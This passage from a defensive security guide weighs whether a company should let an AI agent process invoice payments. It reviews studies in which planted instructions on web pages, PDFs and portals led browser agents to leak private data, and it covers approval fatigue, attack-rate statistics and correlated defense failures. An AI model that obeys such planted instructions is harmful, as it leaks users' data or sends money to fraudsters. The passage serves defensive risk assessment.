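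The study demonstrated the theft in one browser. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet could also read framed content and type into pages, as the theft required, but they didn't follow the researchers' simple planted instruction. In all four browsers, the separation between sites depended on the agent's resistance to injection. Turning off access to page code might not have restored that separation, because Atlas and Claude seemed to read frames from other sites through screenshots.

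The remaining three (Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox AI Mode) neither read frames nor typed into pages. According to the University of Washington, Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser and had the most limited features. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research with gifts.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leaked private data. The agents handled the data on an imitation of a site such as a bank, then opened another site with a planted instruction to reveal it. The published counts total 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comet had resisted Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction, but that was evidently a poor predictor of how it would handle a better one.

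The accounts agent has the same problem if it reads email and uses the portal in one session. The company could use one session to save the attachments and another, without access to email, to enter the payments.

### Protections in current browser agents

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would retire its Atlas browser on August 9. Stan reports that Atlas's features were moving to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser and can also use one on OpenAI's servers (*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). OpenAI also offers an extension that lets its Codex agent use Chrome.

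The table compares that extension, as OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* described it in June 2026, with three other products. The Gemini entry comes from Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), the Claude entry from Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and the Comet entry from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents.

| Browser agent | Limits on sites | When the user has to confirm | Automatic checks |
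|---|---|---|---|
| Codex extension (OpenAI) | Lists of allowed and blocked sites | Before each new site, unless the user turns this off; whenever it wants browsing history | None listed for the extension |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Only sites relevant to the task | Before banking and medical sites, sign-ins with saved passwords, payments and messages | A detector on every page; a second model that reviews each action without seeing the page |
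| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | An administrator's list of allowed sites; some categories blocked | Before financial sites and certain high-risk actions; before every action in manual mode | Detectors for incoming content and for proposed actions |
| Comet (Perplexity) | None documented | No approval steps once a task starts | Defenses against injection |

Some of these protections are more reliable than others. Chrome checks a fixed list before the agent opens a banking site, so a planted instruction can't stop it from asking the user first. Before a payment, the agent will only "try to pause", which depends partly on a model recognizing the payment. Google's full design separates sites the agent may read from sites where it may also act, but the first version tracked only the second group.

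Anthropic has moved away from asking users to approve every action. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Users can still choose manual approval.

Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts or work accounts with sensitive company data. That covers most of the accounts agent's job, so the company shouldn't use the extension for it and would need a purpose-built agent with a restricted portal account instead. None of the protections in the table caps spending, so the company has to set a cap in the portal or at the bank.

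### Why people approve too much

People who see many harmless approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, however. The testers also weren't protecting their own code or money, so an accounts clerk might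 do better.

People may pay more attention to rare, specific requests, but making requests rarer isn't enough to catch most dangerous commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do engage with some questions, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and the fall to 5% later also supports asking less often.

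Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which gives more specific warnings. It labels information with the site it came from and interrupts the user only when the agent is about to write it to a different site. In their tests, it reduced leaks to zero and added 2% to 6% to running time. They didn't measure how carefully people responded to the warnings. The accounts agent normally copies details from emails to the portal, so a warning could appear for every invoice and soon become routine.

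Yuhao Wu and colleagues studied what influences users' permission decisions and trained a model to predict them. Its predictions could reduce the number of permission requests, but a model trained on habitual approvals may approve too much.

A better approval request for the accounts agent would appear when a value doesn't match the company's records. It would show both values side by side, such as the account number on the invoice and the one on file. The portal should generate the request, because a fooled agent could describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The company can also measure how carefully approvers check requests by occasionally adding a fake payment that should be rejected to their queue, with safeguards that prevent any money from moving.

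### How much testing is enough

The company can decide whether to deploy the agent as follows:

1. Assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, and list what its logins and tools would allow. If the company couldn't bear the result, it should remove permissions or leave the task to staff.
2. Before testing, set the largest acceptable loss and the smallest amount of useful work that would justify the agent.
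3. Run clean invoices through the complete system and count mistakes and unnecessary referrals to a clerk.
4. Attack the same system in each language, with a tester who can revise failed attacks.
5. Use the results to estimate how high the true success rate could be, and compare it with the number of attacks the company expects.
6. Have the manager responsible for payments accept or reject the remaining risk in writing.
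7. Start with a low spending cap, keep full logs and name someone who can stop the agent. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

The acceptable attack success rate depends on the task. Willison called 11.2%, the result for an early version of Claude's browser extension with its defenses on, a "catastrophic failure rate". Even 1% can be too high if there are many attempts, because 100 independent attempts have a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of at least one success. At that rate, a company that handles 1,000 invoices a month, one of which contains an attack, would face 12 attempts a year and an 11% chance of at least one success. A fraud campaign could bring 100 attempts in a week.

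As with the matched test, a score of zero only sets an upper limit on the true rate. Zero successes in 300 independent trials puts that rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models with the automatic check on, but the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The upper limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but it is closer to 4% if repeated runs of a scenario tend to give the same result.

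Testing alone can't establish very low attack success rates with a reasonable number of trials. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the company would need an attack success rate of about 0.05% or less. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 5,840 independent trials with no successful attacks, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

Permission limits help because they reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. With 12 attacks a year, a success rate of 1% and a maximum loss of $20,000 per attack, the expected annual loss is at most

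$$12 \times 0.01 \times \$20{,}000 = \$2{,}400$$

The company can compare this with the staff time it expects to save. It should also ask whether it could absorb several losses in one week, because an attacker who finds an invoice that works will probably reuse it.

### When one attack defeats several defenses

Suppose the agent follows 10% of planted instructions, the detector misses 10% of them and the approver overlooks 10%. If the same attacks defeat all three defenses, 10% of attacks get through. That is a hundred times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three rates as if the defenses failed independently.

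The correct calculation for two defenses is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

The last term is the second defense's failure rate on attacks that have already got past the first. This rate can be much higher than the second defense's overall failure rate. For example, a clear instruction in Thai could get past both an English phrase filter and a clerk who reads only English.

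The experiment with coding commands shows such an overlap. Anthropic's automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' failures had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16. They caught six, so adding human review to the automatic check would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110.

The company should test every defense on the same set of attacks and count how many attacks get past all the defenses. It should also choose defenses that rely on different information. For example, software that compares account numbers digit by digit is unaffected by how persuasive an invoice is.

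### The accounts agent's decision

The company could let the agent prepare payments to existing suppliers with verified account numbers and open purchase orders. Staff would handle new suppliers, bank account changes and invoices without a purchase order. The table lists the terms.

| Input | Possible harm | Defense chosen | Test required | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned invoice | Wrong account or amount, extra payee | Mask the scan; let the reading model return only fixed fields; check them against records; give the agent no right to add payees | Adaptive attacks in English, Thai, Arabic and Japanese | A false invoice that matches a real order; wasted clerk time |
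| PDF character layer | Hidden charge or account number | Send only images of the visible pages | PDFs whose hidden text differs from the page | False values on the visible page |
| Email and attachment names | Leaked mail, wrong file opened | Separate read-only session; convert text to images; verify the sender's address | Instructions to forward mail or choose another file | An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox |
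| Supplier names and references in the portal | Changes to another supplier's payment | Mask these fields; start a new session for each invoice; give the agent no right to edit or delete | Planted text in a copy of the portal, with a check of its database | A field that the masking rules miss |
| Portal notices and pop-ups | Visit to a malicious site, unwanted change | Allow only the portal's address; mask outside content | Fake notices at the start and end of sessions | An attacker who takes over the portal |
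| Request to change a bank account | Payment to a fraudster | Keep the old number; have a clerk call the supplier on a known number | Staged requests to staff | A clerk who skips the call or whom the caller deceives |
| Draft payment awaiting approval | Habitual approval of a bad payment | Show mismatches beside the records; cap payments | Fake bad payments in the queue | Losses up to the cap |

If the agent sends most genuine invoices to a clerk, the company gains little by deploying it. This could happen, because SA-CUA, which checks values in a similar way, completed only 8% to 36% of the email tasks described earlier. In that case, the company could improve its records and matching rules or keep the work with staff, but it shouldn't loosen the account-number check to raise the completion rate.

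### Changes that require retesting

An approval applies only to the system that the company tested. Each of these changes should trigger new tests before the agent handles real payments again:

- **A new model.** Wang and colleagues found that planted instructions on imitation Reddit pages extracted insurance data in 76% of runs when the BrowserOS browser used GPT-5.4-mini, but in 7% when it used GPT-5.4. On imitation Google Forms pages, the rates were 98% and 100%. A better model can therefore remove one weakness and leave another. The company should rerun the full set of attacks and clean invoices, including for any fallback model.
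- **A new language.** If a supplier starts writing in Vietnamese, for example, the company needs to test the model, the detector and the clerks with it.
- **A new image resolution.** The matched test and the accuracy checks both need repeating.
- **A new tool.** The company should update its list of entry points, work out the worst case again and then test the complete agent.

Vendors can make such changes without the company doing anything. During Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, an update let Gemini in Chrome type into web pages. Anthropic said in October 2026 that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on several plans. The company should lock the model version and permission settings where it can, and assign someone to read the release notes.
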